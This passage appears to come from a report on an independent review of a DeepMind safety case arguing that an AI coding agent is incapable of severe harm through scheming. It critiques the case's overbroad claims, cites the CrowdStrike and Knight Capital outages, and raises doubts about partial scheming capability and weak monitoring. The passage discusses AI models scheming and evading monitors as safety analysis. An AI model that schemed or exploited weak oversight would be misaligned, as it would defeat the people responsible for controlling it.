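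The reviewers found that the diagram's top claim is broader than the argument in the text. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, and the abstract says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of it. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the diagram's claim broader on purpose. But a board member who read only the diagram would get a stronger assurance than the abstract gives.

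They also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Their best counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software deployment. This example is weaker because the loss is below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. Both accidents began when one bad change reached production, the same event feared in the coding agent's case.

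It is unclear how much the structured method contributed to these findings, since no second team reviewed the same case without it. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the concerns the team later developed, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them.

At the end, the reviewers went back to their first lists and found several significant doubts that the structured review had not developed further. One was that DeepMind's case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly capable of it. Another was that a model needs little stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
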